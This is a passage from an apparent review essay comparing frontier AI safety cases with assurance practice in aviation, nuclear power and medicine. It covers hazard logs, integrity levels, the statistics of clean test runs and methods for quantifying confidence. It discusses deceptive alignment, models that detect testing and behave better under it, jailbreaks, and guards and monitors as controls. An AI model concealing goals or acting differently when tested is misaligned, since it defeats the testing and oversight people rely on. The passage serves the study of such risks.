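Feakins and colleagues also question how the AI papers decide which harms count. Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Goal misspecification, in which developers train a model towards a goal that isn't quite the one they meant, is a well-known hazard. Does it become a hazardous event only when the damage reaches billions, and who decides? Limiting a safety case's claims to catastrophes is defensible, but limiting engineers' search for hazards in the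 same way is riskier, because a flaw that has so far done only minor harm may be the best available warning of a worse one.

Buhl and colleagues say AI developers can't simply copy the older industries here, because many established risk assessment techniques are hard to apply to a frontier model when nobody understands its mechanisms and people can use it for almost anything. Goemans and colleagues suggest that the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases is perhaps uncertainty about whether developers have found all the relevant risks. They are probably right that nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model. But hazard analysis never guaranteed completeness, as the pump patient who skips lunch shows. It produces a list that other people can check for gaps, and a developer could write one for a frontier model today.

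### Safety decisions made before release

Through-life assurance means building and updating the justification for safety from first design to retirement, not only at release. Feakins and colleagues argue for it by comparison with aircraft engines. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of physical harm, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Engineers do run tests, such as for bird strikes, but testing is one step among many. Feakins and colleagues read the AI papers as treating a model as safe because its developer can't find anything wrong with it at release, which they say no other safety-critical industry would accept.

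Leveson goes further and holds that nobody can argue safety into a complex system after building it. Early decisions affect safety most and are the hardest to reverse. A team that finds a serious problem during final checks therefore has a strong incentive to choose a small patch it can defend as safe enough over a redesign that would work better. This adds to her point about confirmation bias, because even a team that looks honestly for faults at release may find them too late to fix properly.

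The engine comparison describes inability arguments accurately, but it is a little unfair to them. A jet engine always has enough energy to kill people, so its safety has to come from the design, whereas a weak model can be safe without anyone having designed it to be. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They also ask developers to demonstrate a margin of safety by testing models on easier versions of the dangerous tasks. If a model fails even those, its training history matters less. As models improve, the margin shrinks and the engine comparison gets stronger. It is stronger still for control arguments, which depend on designed safeguards.

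Feakins and colleagues give examples of what a record of design decisions would contain. The developer might change how it trains a model to limit what the model knows about weapons. Before building an architecture that performs better but whose reasoning people can't read, managers might consider whether to adopt it. Clymer and colleagues leave most of this out because they focus on deployment decisions. They say only that their framework could be adapted to decisions about continuing training.

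AI researchers have considered the rest of the life cycle, though. Buhl and colleagues want the developer to start the safety case during development, so that safety is part of the design. A rough draft of the argument would show where the model needs safeguards, such as filtering its training data. After release, the developer would keep measuring whatever the argument depends on, for example how often the model refuses harmful requests. The developer would also update the safety case when someone finds a new jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards.

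This is close to what York asks for. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge the discussion but call it brief, and the sketch in the same paper supports their complaint. In that sketch, Buhl and colleagues record the imaginary model's size, the computation used to train it, and the fine-tuning that made it "helpful, harmless, and honest". The argument depends on the model staying below certain capability limits, and these facts play no part in it except to help determine when a new safety case is due.

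*Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025) presents safety cases as a way to demonstrate safety to decision-makers, and lists open questions about how to write them. Feakins and colleagues say the paper mentions steps to take during development but explores them little. They also object that the paper's proposed separate "pretraining safety case" would break up the assessment of the whole system. This objection is weak, because a safety case written before training would make a developer think about hazards when Leveson says it matters most, and York's own example also divides the safeguards by stage.

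Feakins and colleagues are more persuasive about organisations. They read Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments about a developer's culture matter only for less capable systems, and suggest the opposite may be true. The more capable and opaque a model is, the more its safety depends on the people running it. The Nimrod's safety case failed partly because of cost-cutting and poor supervision, which no test of the aircraft would have revealed.

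A more basic defence of the AI papers is that training doesn't let a developer specify a model's behaviour the way an engineer specifies the thickness of a turbine blade. The developer chooses data and rewards, trains the model, and then has to test it to find out what it does. Safety cases would then depend mostly on tests at release because there is little else to rely on.

The best evidence against this defence comes from a medical model. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learned by trial and reward to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The treatment includes a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A sudden change of dose can make blood pressure crash or surge, or disturb the heart's rhythm, so the researchers treated such changes as a hazard and checked for them. The model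 recommended a large change between consecutive doses in 756 of 2,160 cases (35%). Clinicians had made such a change in 60 of the same cases (3%).

The researchers then changed what the model learned from. They removed one input, added the relative change in dose, and gave the model a new penalty. Slightly simplified, the quantity that training tries to minimise became

L(θ) = E[(Q_target − Q(s, a; θ))²] + λ₁ max(|Q(s, a; θ)| − Q_thresh, 0) + λ₂ max(|V_change| − 0.75, 0)

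Here Q(s, a; θ) is the model's estimate of how well treatment a will turn out for a patient in state s. The first term penalises errors in that estimate and the second penalises estimates that are too extreme. Both were in the original model, but the last term is new. V_change is the recommended dose minus the previous one, in micrograms per kilogram per minute. A change of 0.75 or less adds no penalty, while a jump of 1.25 adds 0.5λ₂, where λ₂ is the weight given to this term. After retraining, the model recommended large changes in 170 cases, or 8%.

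Although nobody specified this model's behaviour the way engineers specify a turbine blade, the researchers knew the hazard, changed the training to address it, and could measure the result. The 8% is still nearly three times the clinicians' rate, and it doesn't measure whether patients would do better. This hazard was also easier to measure because it was a single number. Dangerous help with a weapon is much harder to measure, because it depends on what the user already knows and what the answer adds. Training limits what a frontier developer can guarantee, but the developer can still record which hazards it trained against, what it changed, and how much difference that made.

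### Evidence without an argument

Feakins and colleagues criticize the cyberattack template for giving no argument that connects one of its claims to the evidence for it. The claim, labelled C2.2, is that the AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Goemans and colleagues put three kinds of evidence directly under it: the developer monitors for new kinds of attack, has a procedure for revising the safety case if one appears, and has an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. The notation they use, CAE, is meant to make the argument from evidence to claim explicit.

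This may look like pedantry about boxes in a diagram. But to get from the evidence to anything like the claim, a developer would have to argue roughly as follows:

1. Monitoring will reveal a novel attack soon after someone first uses the model for it.
2. The developer will then quickly restrict or withdraw the model.
3. The harm done before that point will be small enough to accept.

Even then, the conclusion would be that the risk is acceptable, not that there is none, since an emergency plan can't rule out an emergency. Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters for this reasoning: harm could happen faster than monitoring can catch it, and developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down. Writing out the steps makes it clear that the speed of the harm threatens steps 1 and 3, while the incentives threaten step 2. Step 2 also fails for a model whose weights are public, since the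 developer can't recall the copies. Goemans and colleagues leave both defeaters for a fuller safety case to answer.

They also depart from their own advice. They say that claims near the top of a safety case tend to be too vague to prove directly, and that writers must refine them until evidence can support them. Yet they don't refine C2.2, which is very broad and only two levels below the overall objective. They explain that nobody can test for unforeseen attacks, which makes monitoring a sensible fallback. As a result, the thinnest argument in the template covers the attacks that a hazard analysis would have missed.

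The rest of the template is stronger. At most steps of the argument about conventional attacks, Goemans and colleagues add a side-claim that the breakdown is adequate, though they leave several of these side-claims as assumptions.

AI researchers can reply that these documents are only research outlines. Goemans and colleagues say that a safety case covering every risk over a system's life doesn't seem feasible today. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) explains that AISI's alignment team uses safety cases to break broad claims about safety into smaller research problems that people can work on in parallel.

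This is a good answer to complaints about missing hazard analysis and design records, because the sketch is about an imaginary model and there is no system to analyse. It doesn't excuse the gap under C2.2, because a template is meant to get the structure of the argument right, and a developer who filled this one in faithfully would copy the gap. It also wouldn't excuse faults in a safety case about a real model, such as the one Google DeepMind published.

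### "Hard standards" and "risk cases"

Two other objections in the York paper depend on a less generous reading of Clymer and colleagues, who recommend turning safety cases into "hard standards" (clear-cut requirements) where appropriate. Feakins and colleagues object that hard standards are rigid, while a safety case should change with the system, and that the proposal undermines the flexibility that justifies safety cases.

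Clymer and colleagues want to derive rules from the safety case rather than freeze it. Their example is Anthropic's commitment to secure a model's weights if the model can survive and copy itself on the internet. The argument behind the rule is that a model is probably safe if it can't replicate on its own, or if the developer has secured its weights and monitors it well enough. Clymer and colleagues want people to state openly how such rules follow from a safety argument. This would avoid the fault that Rushby found in the aircraft software standard DO-178B, whose committee never wrote its argument down.

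Their other example of a hard standard is the ten-mile rule for aircraft navigation. Leveson classes this rule as goal-based, so a standard can be hard without dictating the design. Feakins and colleagues could reasonably worry that a rule will stay in force after the reasons for it no longer hold. But they too would like industry standards for frontier AI, similar to the safety integrity levels that carmakers use.

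The disagreement over "risk cases" is mostly about the name. Clymer and colleagues suggest that outside experts write a document arguing that the system is dangerous, and that regulators review it alongside the safety case. The two sides would exchange several rounds of argument and meet in person, as the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees do. Regulators could fund the experts so that at least as much effort goes into finding faults as into defending the system.

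Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence have already reviewed and rejected risk cases, which were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. They are right about the origin, since Haddon-Cave proposed "Risk Case" as a new name for the safety case. But Clymer and colleagues propose a second document written by different people, and a ministry's decision against a replacement is weak evidence about whether a second document would work. QNX found twenty-odd problems when it started recording doubts, which suggests that it might.

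### York's own example

Feakins and colleagues give their own example of a safety argument in GSN. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in a stated operational context. Below this are two hazardous events. In one, the model gives users dangerous knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's goals while concealing different ones. For both, they argue that the developer has put sufficient controls in place during development, at deployment and afterwards.

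To limit weapons knowledge, the developer filters the training data, trains the model not to reveal any such knowledge it still learns, gives access only to identified users, and monitors the model's output. To address deceptive alignment, the developer trains the model so that its stated reasoning more closely matches how it reaches its answers, and monitors for mismatches between the two after release. The developer also examines the model's internals for signs that it can detect when it is being tested.

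This covers more of a model's life than the cyberattack template does, but it isn't more rigorous. Most of the evidence is blanks, such as an "X%" decrease in harmful outputs or "X hours" of attacks before a jailbreak. Blanks are normal in a template, but Feakins and colleagues don't say how large X has to be for the controls to count as sufficient. Filtering the data might halve harmful outputs compared with earlier models, but a reader who doesn't know how harmful those models were can't tell whether half is low enough. Goemans and colleagues do set a standard by requiring that the model not raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.

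Some links in the argument are also weak. One goal is that examining the model's internals "increased understanding" of its situational awareness. Understanding may help a developer choose a control, but it is not itself a control, and the goal would be met even if the developer learned that the model was deceiving them. The evidence is attached directly to the goals, as it is under C2.2. GSN permits this, but the reader has to guess why the evidence is enough.

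The hazard analysis is missing too. Feakins and colleagues end their list of hazardous events with "etc" and mark where a developer should justify confidence that the list is complete. They also leave the developer to choose between two published definitions of deceptive alignment, so the developer would have to define the hazard before controlling it. Unlike Goemans and colleagues, they include no defeaters.

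None of this refutes the critics' argument, since they can be right about other people's safety cases without writing a better one. They present their example as a basic illustration, meant partly to help its writers notice gaps. But if it is judged as an illustration, the sketches they criticise should be too.

### The BIG argument

York's more developed alternative is the BIG argument, which stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. Habli and colleagues divide a safety case into linked modules. The top module is an ethical argument about whether the people affected share the benefits and the remaining risks fairly. The next covers the whole system in its setting, including the people who use it. It depends on arguments about the AI models inside the system, with separate modules for single-purpose and general-purpose models. A reviewer should be able to trace each possible harm down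 to a safety requirement, and from there to the data and measurements the developer used.

Their clearest example is a satellite system that detects wildfires. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire. To address this, the researchers require the system to locate a fire to within 200 metres, report it within three hours of its start, and identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument picks up in the area. Another hazard is a false alarm that sends crews to the wrong place, so the system must produce no more false alarms than the current one, which averages 52 a month. A more sensitive detector would miss fewer fires but raise more false alarms. With both requirements written down, the designers have to deal with this conflict before they train the model.

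The BIG argument is much less developed for frontier models. Habli and colleagues adopt the four families of argument from Clymer and colleagues, redraw them in GSN, and insist on definitions of terms such as "unacceptable outcomes". Their one worked example for these models is a set of tests that the British and American AI safety institutes ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Feakins and colleagues consider this kind of evidence insufficient on its own. Habli is also an author of the Feakins paper, which suggests that York's methods don't yet supply what frontier developers lack.

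The BIG argument does add attention to context. Habli and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model doesn't cause harm alone. A person who wants to make a weapon also needs materials and equipment, and safeguards can apply there too. They recommend that developers make sure models don't hide their behaviour during tests, whatever the models will be used for, and assess other risks as soon as someone decides on a use. Buhl and colleagues recognise that this is difficult for a company that sells general access, and suggest that safety cases for more capable models may have to cover specific applications instead of general release.

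### One hazard worked through

The cyberattack template contains a hazardous event that can show what the missing steps would produce. A technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit a flaw in the software that runs critical infrastructure. Besides listing hazards, a hazard log records what the developer is doing about each and who is responsible. With invented details, the steps might look like this:

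- Hazard log entry: the model can find exploitable flaws in industrial control software, and a non-expert could use it to shut down a water plant. Possible causes are attack code in the training data, training that rewards the model for solving security puzzles, and users who pose as authorised testers. The head of cyber safety is responsible for the entry.
- Derived safety requirement: at least 95% of non-experts who use the released system must score below the level of a cybersecurity apprentice on a set of hacking tasks. If the developer detects a real attack, it must cut off the account within an hour.
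- Controls: the developer removes attack code from the training data, trains the model to refuse such requests, and filters its answers. In a trial, 58 of 60 non-experts stay below the apprentice level. The other two succeed by splitting the task into questions that look harmless.
- Accepted residual risk: a patient user can still get help by splitting up the task. A named executive accepts this in writing, gives reasons, and lists events that would reopen the entry, such as a new jailbreak.

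Goemans and colleagues already include the hazardous event and the comparison with an apprentice. The log adds causes, which trace back to the developer's training choices, and names a person accountable for the remaining risk. The one-hour limit also supplies part of the argument missing under C2.2, because a reviewer can now ask whether an hour is fast enough.

Feakins and colleagues work through a similar example for weapons knowledge but don't finish it. The developer can't remove all such knowledge from the training data, so it trains the model on human ratings of its answers. Because that method is imperfect, the developer also trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. They then say that the risk owner may accept an increase in sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. But sycophancy is a possible side effect of training on human ratings.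 They don't state how much risk from weapons knowledge remains or who accepts it, which are the main things a residual risk entry should record.

A completed log can still mislead, as the "Tolerable" rating for the Nimrod's fire risk did. In the invented trial, 58 of the 60 non-experts, or about 97%, stayed below the apprentice level, which meets the 95% requirement. But if one non-expert in ten could really reach that level, a trial of 60 people would still find two or fewer of them about 5% of the time. The 95% figure is also open to question, because the developer would have had to choose it. Developers in other industries derive such requirements from regulations and established standards, which Feakins and colleagues acknowledge frontier AI doesn't have yet.

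## How much confidence is enough: the comparison with nuclear power and aviation

Aircraft makers and reactor operators work to published regulatory limits, which get stricter as the possible harm gets worse. Some safety engineers want AI developers to meet similar limits, and doubt that developers' current tests could show that a model meets them.

### Limits on risk in older industries

A tolerable risk is one that a society will live with in return for some benefit. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial reactors, was one of the first to quantify it. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, quote his proposal for nuclear power. His upper bound was one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk he thought people accept in routine living. His design target was far lower, about a hundredth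 of the minimal risk everybody faces from natural hazards. Starr got both figures by comparing reactors with other dangers, so he didn't need a record of reactor accidents.

Sir Frank Layfield, who ran the public inquiry into Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power was tolerable for workers and the public. He wanted public opinion to underlie the guidelines. HSE's scheme has three regions, according to its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, risks in the bottom region are broadly acceptable, and risks in between are tolerable only if they are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). An operator in the middle region therefore can't stop improving a plant just because its risk is below the unacceptable level. HSE's *Reducing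 Risks, Protecting People* later extended the scheme to other industries, and most people who commented on the draft accepted that it could apply anywhere.

Engineers then turn a tolerable risk into a target for a particular piece of equipment, and many use safety integrity levels (SILs) to do this. Suppose a storage tank would burst once in ten years without protection, and the tolerable rate is once in 50,000 years. An automatic shut-off valve has to reduce the risk 5,000-fold, so it may fail no more than once in 5,000 times that it is needed. That puts the valve in SIL 3, which covers reductions of between 1,000 and 10,000 times. SIL 4, the highest level, covers reductions of up to 100,000 times.

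Civil aviation starts from how bad a failure would be. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises five classes, and the lowest, failures with no effect on safety, has no limit. For the other four, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these guidelines:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
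| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The manufacturer must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British regulator estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that faults in the design of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. It concluded that all such faults together should cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. Checking that total by analysing every hazard proved impractical, so the regulator assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each a hundredth of the allowance, or one in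 a billion per flight hour. The figure therefore rests on a rough estimate of the accident rate and a guess at the number of possible failures. The FAA keeps it because aircraft designed under this guidance have been acceptably safe in service, but warns that meeting it isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

The FAA accepts that nobody can test a complex system exhaustively, so it also looks at how the manufacturer developed it, and expects more rigour where a failure would do more harm. This is why DO-178B set more objectives for software that could bring down an aircraft than for less critical software.

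### What AI developers put in place of a limit

Frontier safety frameworks have mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes the five-level scale that Anthropic used at the time. Level 2 was for models that showed early signs of dangerous capabilities, such as giving instructions for a bioweapon that were too unreliable to be useful. A level like this is roughly equivalent to a severity class, since it indicates how much harm the model could do. It doesn't set a limit on how likely that harm may be, as the right-hand column of the FAA's table does.

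The current frameworks partly fill that column. Anthropic's Risk Reports are supposed to quantify the risk from its deployed models, and Google's framework includes an assessment of residual risk. But each company makes its own assessment and decides how much risk to accept.

Khlaaf, whose criticism of self-set risk levels came up earlier, works at the AI Now Institute, as does her co-author Sarah Myers West. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

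1. Dangerous technologies such as nuclear power already have risk thresholds, and regulators and elected representatives helped to set them.
2. AI companies have substituted weaker thresholds of their own while keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering.
3. Military systems and critical infrastructure must meet the established thresholds, whatever technology is inside them.
4. Foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products run, therefore have no place in such systems until somebody shows that the thresholds are met.

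The claim about established thresholds is sound for nuclear power. Khlaaf and Myers West follow Starr in holding that an engineer's job in a democracy ends with measuring the risk, and that the public decides through its institutions how much to accept. Layfield's recommendation fits this view well. Aviation's one-in-a-billion figure fits it less well, because the regulator's own staff worked it out from rough estimates. The established thresholds also apply only to particular uses. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that no aviation authority certifies a "generic" vehicle, and by the same reasoning no established threshold covers a chatbot that people can use for anything.

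Khlaaf and Myers West support their claim that companies have substituted weaker thresholds with frameworks from early 2025 and before. Google DeepMind's included a "robustness target" that depended on a safety case. They object that this is backwards, since a safety case should show that a system meets a target somebody has already set. They are right about the overall level of risk, but engineers routinely derive lower-level targets from a safety argument. The one-hour limit for cutting off an attacker's account, for example, came from the hazard log. Their objection to Anthropic's "affirmative case" is stronger. The company was to argue that its models would not cause "large-scale catastrophe", but it neither defined a catastrophe nor gave a probability. Khlaaf and Myers West also object to how AI companies use the term "red-teaming". In cybersecurity it means staging an attack to find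 out whether an organisation detects it and responds, but AI companies use it to mean prompting a model until it produces something harmful.

This shows that the companies' thresholds were vague, but it is harder to establish whether they were weaker, because the units differ. Clymer and colleagues gave an example limit of a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over a period of deployment. If the period is a year, that is about one in nine million per hour, over a hundred times looser than aviation's one in a billion. But aviation's limit applies to each aircraft and each type of failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year could stay within it and still have a 0.3% chance every year of a crash from one type of failure, three times the AI figure. However, a crash kills hundreds of people at most, and Clymer and colleagues had thousands of deaths in mind. Buhl and colleagues'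 sketch sets a limit of one in ten million per year, which is stricter than either. AI researchers can evidently write down a strict limit, but showing that a real model meets it is much harder.

The argument is strongest on military and critical uses. An officer who reads "safety case" in a supplier's documents will assume the term has its usual meaning in defence, and may approve a system that only looks compliant. Khlaaf and Myers West also reject the idea that an AI system need only do as well as an average person, since it fails in different ways from people and its failures are harder to predict. They blame the lower standards on talk of an arms race with China, but their argument about thresholds would hold whatever the motive, because new control software doesn't make a nuclear plant safer.

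Integrity levels apply to safety functions, so a model in a critical system doesn't always have to be as reliable as the system. An unreliable model may be tolerable if something dependable catches its mistakes. The argument also doesn't settle whether a company may release a chatbot to the public, which is the decision most frontier safety cases are about.

### What a clean run of tests can prove

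Suppose a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

In the trial with 60 non-experts, even a perfect result would have put the bound at 3/60, or 5%, which only just meets the 95% requirement.

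Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, applies this to the integrity levels. These limit the chance of failure per use for a function that works on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, and per hour for one that runs continuously.

| Level | Limit per demand | Clean demands needed | Limit per hour | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
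| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

These numbers are for 95% confidence, and 99% confidence requires about 50% more. IEC 61508, the international standard that defines the levels, applies the limits to whole safety functions and sets no such limits for software alone.

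For aviation's limit of one in a billion per hour, the tester would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby's estimate in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) is about 115,000 years, because they require only even odds that the next billion hours will also be free of failures. Even that shorter test would take more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, had already concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods can't establish reliability at this level, even for software designed to tolerate faults.

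AI developers have one advantage, which is that a model can answer 30,000 prompts far sooner than an aircraft can fly 30,000 hours, so testing can feasibly establish a limit of one failure in 10,000. That limit may not be very reassuring, since a model that answered 100 million questions a day and failed on one in 10,000 would fail 10,000 times a day. The main difficulty, though, is that the formula depends on assumptions that Ladkin found hard to satisfy even for ordinary software, and some of them look even harder to satisfy for AI.

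One assumption behind the formula is that future inputs are random draws from the same pool as the test inputs. Ladkin describes software with a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The supplier's records contain no example of that combination, so they look perfect. Then a customer installs the software in a system that occasionally produces it, and the software fails. A jailbreak is a similar kind of input, except that people search for it. An attacker who has tried a thousand phrasings and kept the one that works isn't drawing at random, so a clean run on ordinary questions puts no bound on that attacker's chance of success.

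The tester must also assume that the system behaves the same way under test as it does in use. Another of Ladkin's examples concerns software whose developer assured the assessors that it didn't depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. If developers can be wrong about a dependency in code they wrote, they can also miss one in a model they trained. The dependency that matters most for AI is on signs of being tested. If a model detects such signs and behaves better because of them, more tests of the same kind will produce more misleading passes.

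Testers also have to recognize failures, because any they miss are counted as successes in the formula. It is easy to see that an insulin pump has kept running past its limit, but it may take a biologist to notice that an answer about fermentation would help somebody grow a pathogen.

AI compares more favourably on independence. The mathematics works best for software that returns to the same starting state after every use, as some reactor protection systems do. Ladkin thinks applying it to an operating system, whose state depends on earlier use, is close to infeasible. A chatbot that begins each conversation afresh is more like the protection system, while an agent that works for days and keeps notes is more like the operating system. For such an agent, one "trial" is the whole job. A new version of the model is new software, so in principle the count of trials starts again from zero.

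### How aircraft get by without 340,000 years of testing

Defenders of AI safety cases can fairly reply that no manufacturer has ever demonstrated a one-in-a-billion failure rate through testing, so it would be unreasonable to ask AI developers to do so. Bloomfield and Rushby agree about the testing, but their explanation of why aviation can do without it is less helpful to the defenders' argument.

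Before final testing begins, aircraft engineers have analysed the hazards, written requirements that deal with them, and checked the software against those requirements. If this work leaves them 95% confident that the software has no dangerous faults, testing only has to address the remaining 5%. Bloomfield and Rushby say that, under a conservative form of Bayesian inference, n hours without failure then justify expecting about 10n more, whereas without the earlier work they would justify only even odds of another n. A new aircraft type flies relatively little in its first year. If the fleet will fly 100,000 hours that year, 10,000 hours of testing are enough to start, and the first year's experience then supports the second year's flights.

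So the reply replaces an impossible demand for testing with a demand for understanding. Bloomfield and Rushby say the standard for critical components is near-complete understanding of how they behave, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. A developer without that understanding may not be entitled to the tenfold bonus, and would then have to use the bare formula.

Bloomfield and Rushby apply this to frontier AI in a second paper, *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), which they wrote for a conference that AISI held in November 2024. They describe three ways assurance might go wrong: developers may address the wrong risks, use techniques that are too weak for the right ones, or fail to explain their claims to the public. On the first, they think companies concentrate too much on extreme misuse and too little on everyday harms, which may become intolerable when a model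 repeats them on a vast scale.

Engineers who can't see how a model works have to treat it as a black box, feeding it inputs and judging the outputs. Bloomfield and Rushby think that random tests, red-teaming and similar checks deliver "very low confidence". These checks lack a theory that leads "from something measured to something useful". Engineers have such theories for aircraft software. If a certain kind of structured test finds no errors, they know why this supports the claim that the program contains no unreachable code. Nobody has a comparable reason to infer from a red team's two hundred hours of failure that attackers will fail too.

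More effort with the same methods won't close the gap either, because in their view critical systems need different methods of development. Their example is the fear that a civil reactor might explode like an atomic bomb. An operator could calculate that a meltdown is very unlikely to produce an explosive arrangement of fuel, but it is much more convincing to point out that the core doesn't contain enough fissile material for a nuclear explosion. Inability arguments for AI resemble the argument about fissile material, since they hold that the model lacks what it would need to do the harm. But the evidence for them is like the operator's calculation, because nobody can yet check a model's weights as an engineer can check the contents of a core, and confirm that a piece of dangerous knowledge is missing.

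Bloomfield and Rushby say that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify software against its requirements. They trace the failures to the requirements themselves, as in the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, where engineers hadn't dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor. Aviation's one-in-a-billion target didn't prevent those crashes because it only helps with failures that somebody has identified and classified correctly. This is done through hazard analysis, which York's engineers find missing from AI safety cases, so a developer who copied aviation's target without it would gain very little.

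Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards for models that engineers can't understand. Guards are simpler components that check what the model does and step in when it goes wrong. A reactor's protection system is the standard example. It doesn't need to track everything in the core, because a few measurements such as temperature and pressure show whether the reactor is in a safe range. Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of guards in the company and government frameworks they examined. Those frameworks relied on adjusting the model itself, which the pair compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse".

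This is good advice for an AI system that controls a chemical plant, where a guard can block any command that would push the pressure too high. It works less well for a chatbot, because a guard has to assess an answer's content to decide whether it would help somebody make a weapon, and for now that takes another AI model with weaknesses of its own. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the same problem for self-driving cars, whose guards need AI to detect what is on the road. They suggest several layers of guards, with the simplest and most dependable at the bottom, but it isn't obvious what the bottom layer would be for a conversation about chemistry.

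### Putting a number on an argument

A failure rate describes the system. A safety case also needs a judgement of how much to trust the argument about the system, and it is tempting to express that as a probability as well. The results are discouraging even for good arguments. If a conclusion depends on ten independent steps and each is 95% certain, the confidence in the whole is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A more cautious method is to add up the doubts about each step. If an argument has ten steps and each carries 5% doubt, the total doubt is at most 50%, so confidence in the whole argument is at least 50%, however the steps depend on each other.

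Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on part of the cyberattack template, using Assurance 2.0. They chose the claim about novel attacks, where Goemans and colleagues had relied on monitoring, and made it more specific: the developer will detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. That allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. Each of these three claims rests on some evidence and on an assumption about that evidence, and a further assumption joins them together, which makes seven components. With invented but plausible values for each, the product is

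0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17

The doubts about the seven components add up to 1.5, so the cautious method gives no confidence. To reach 95% confidence in this fragment, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every component. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely hard to achieve, and the full safety case is much larger.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is part of the problem, because it assumes that the steps are independent. The same team and budget may be behind the monitoring and the shutdown, so if one works the other probably will too, and the product is then too low. Multiplication also penalises thoroughness, because an engineer who splits one claim at 95% into two claims, each also at 95%, lowers the total to 90% without learning anything new about the system. Using independent arguments for the same claim can help. Two arguments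 that are each 60% likely to succeed give 84% together, because the claim loses its support only if both fail. Barrett and colleagues mention arguments structured this way but leave open whether any practical method can reach the confidence that catastrophic harms would require.

The input values are another weakness, since experts will disagree about them. Barrett and colleagues suggest having language models play the experts in a Delphi exercise, a method for combining expert estimates, partly because other people can reproduce the result. But a reproducible result can still be wrong. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, point out that a method that always reports "medium" confidence is perfectly repeatable.

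Graydon and Holloway, who worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, examined twelve methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. Most came with a worked example that gave a sensible answer, but when Graydon and Holloway changed the examples slightly, keeping the original weights and rules where they could, nine of the twelve methods gave implausible answers. In one example, they lowered the analyst's trust that the hazard analysis was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%, and confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%, though few people with so little trust in a hazard analysis would still be that sure of the system.

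The method of Ayoub and colleagues, which scores each item of evidence for both sufficiency and insufficiency, was also among the twelve. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with 21 hazards and very poor evidence about one of them. The method still rated the overall argument about 77% sufficient, because good evidence about the other hazards outweighed the bad. When they relabelled 19 of the well-covered hazards as a single hazard, the rating dropped to 8%, although neither the system nor the evidence about it had changed. How finely engineers divide up hazards is largely a matter of taste, so a method this sensitive to it can't support a decision to put a system into service.

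These are extreme cases, and the review doesn't show that the methods do worse on average than an engineer's unaided judgement. Graydon and Holloway argue that the burden of proof is on the people who propose the methods. The closest they found to a test was an experiment with 31 Master's students, whose own ratings differed from one method's output by roughly one category on a five-point scale. The researchers had also used the students' answers to set up the method. The review didn't cover Assurance 2.0, but Bloomfield and Rushby, who proposed it, are also cautious. According to Barrett and colleagues, they advise using such probabilities mainly for less critical systems, which would exclude the cases that worry people most.

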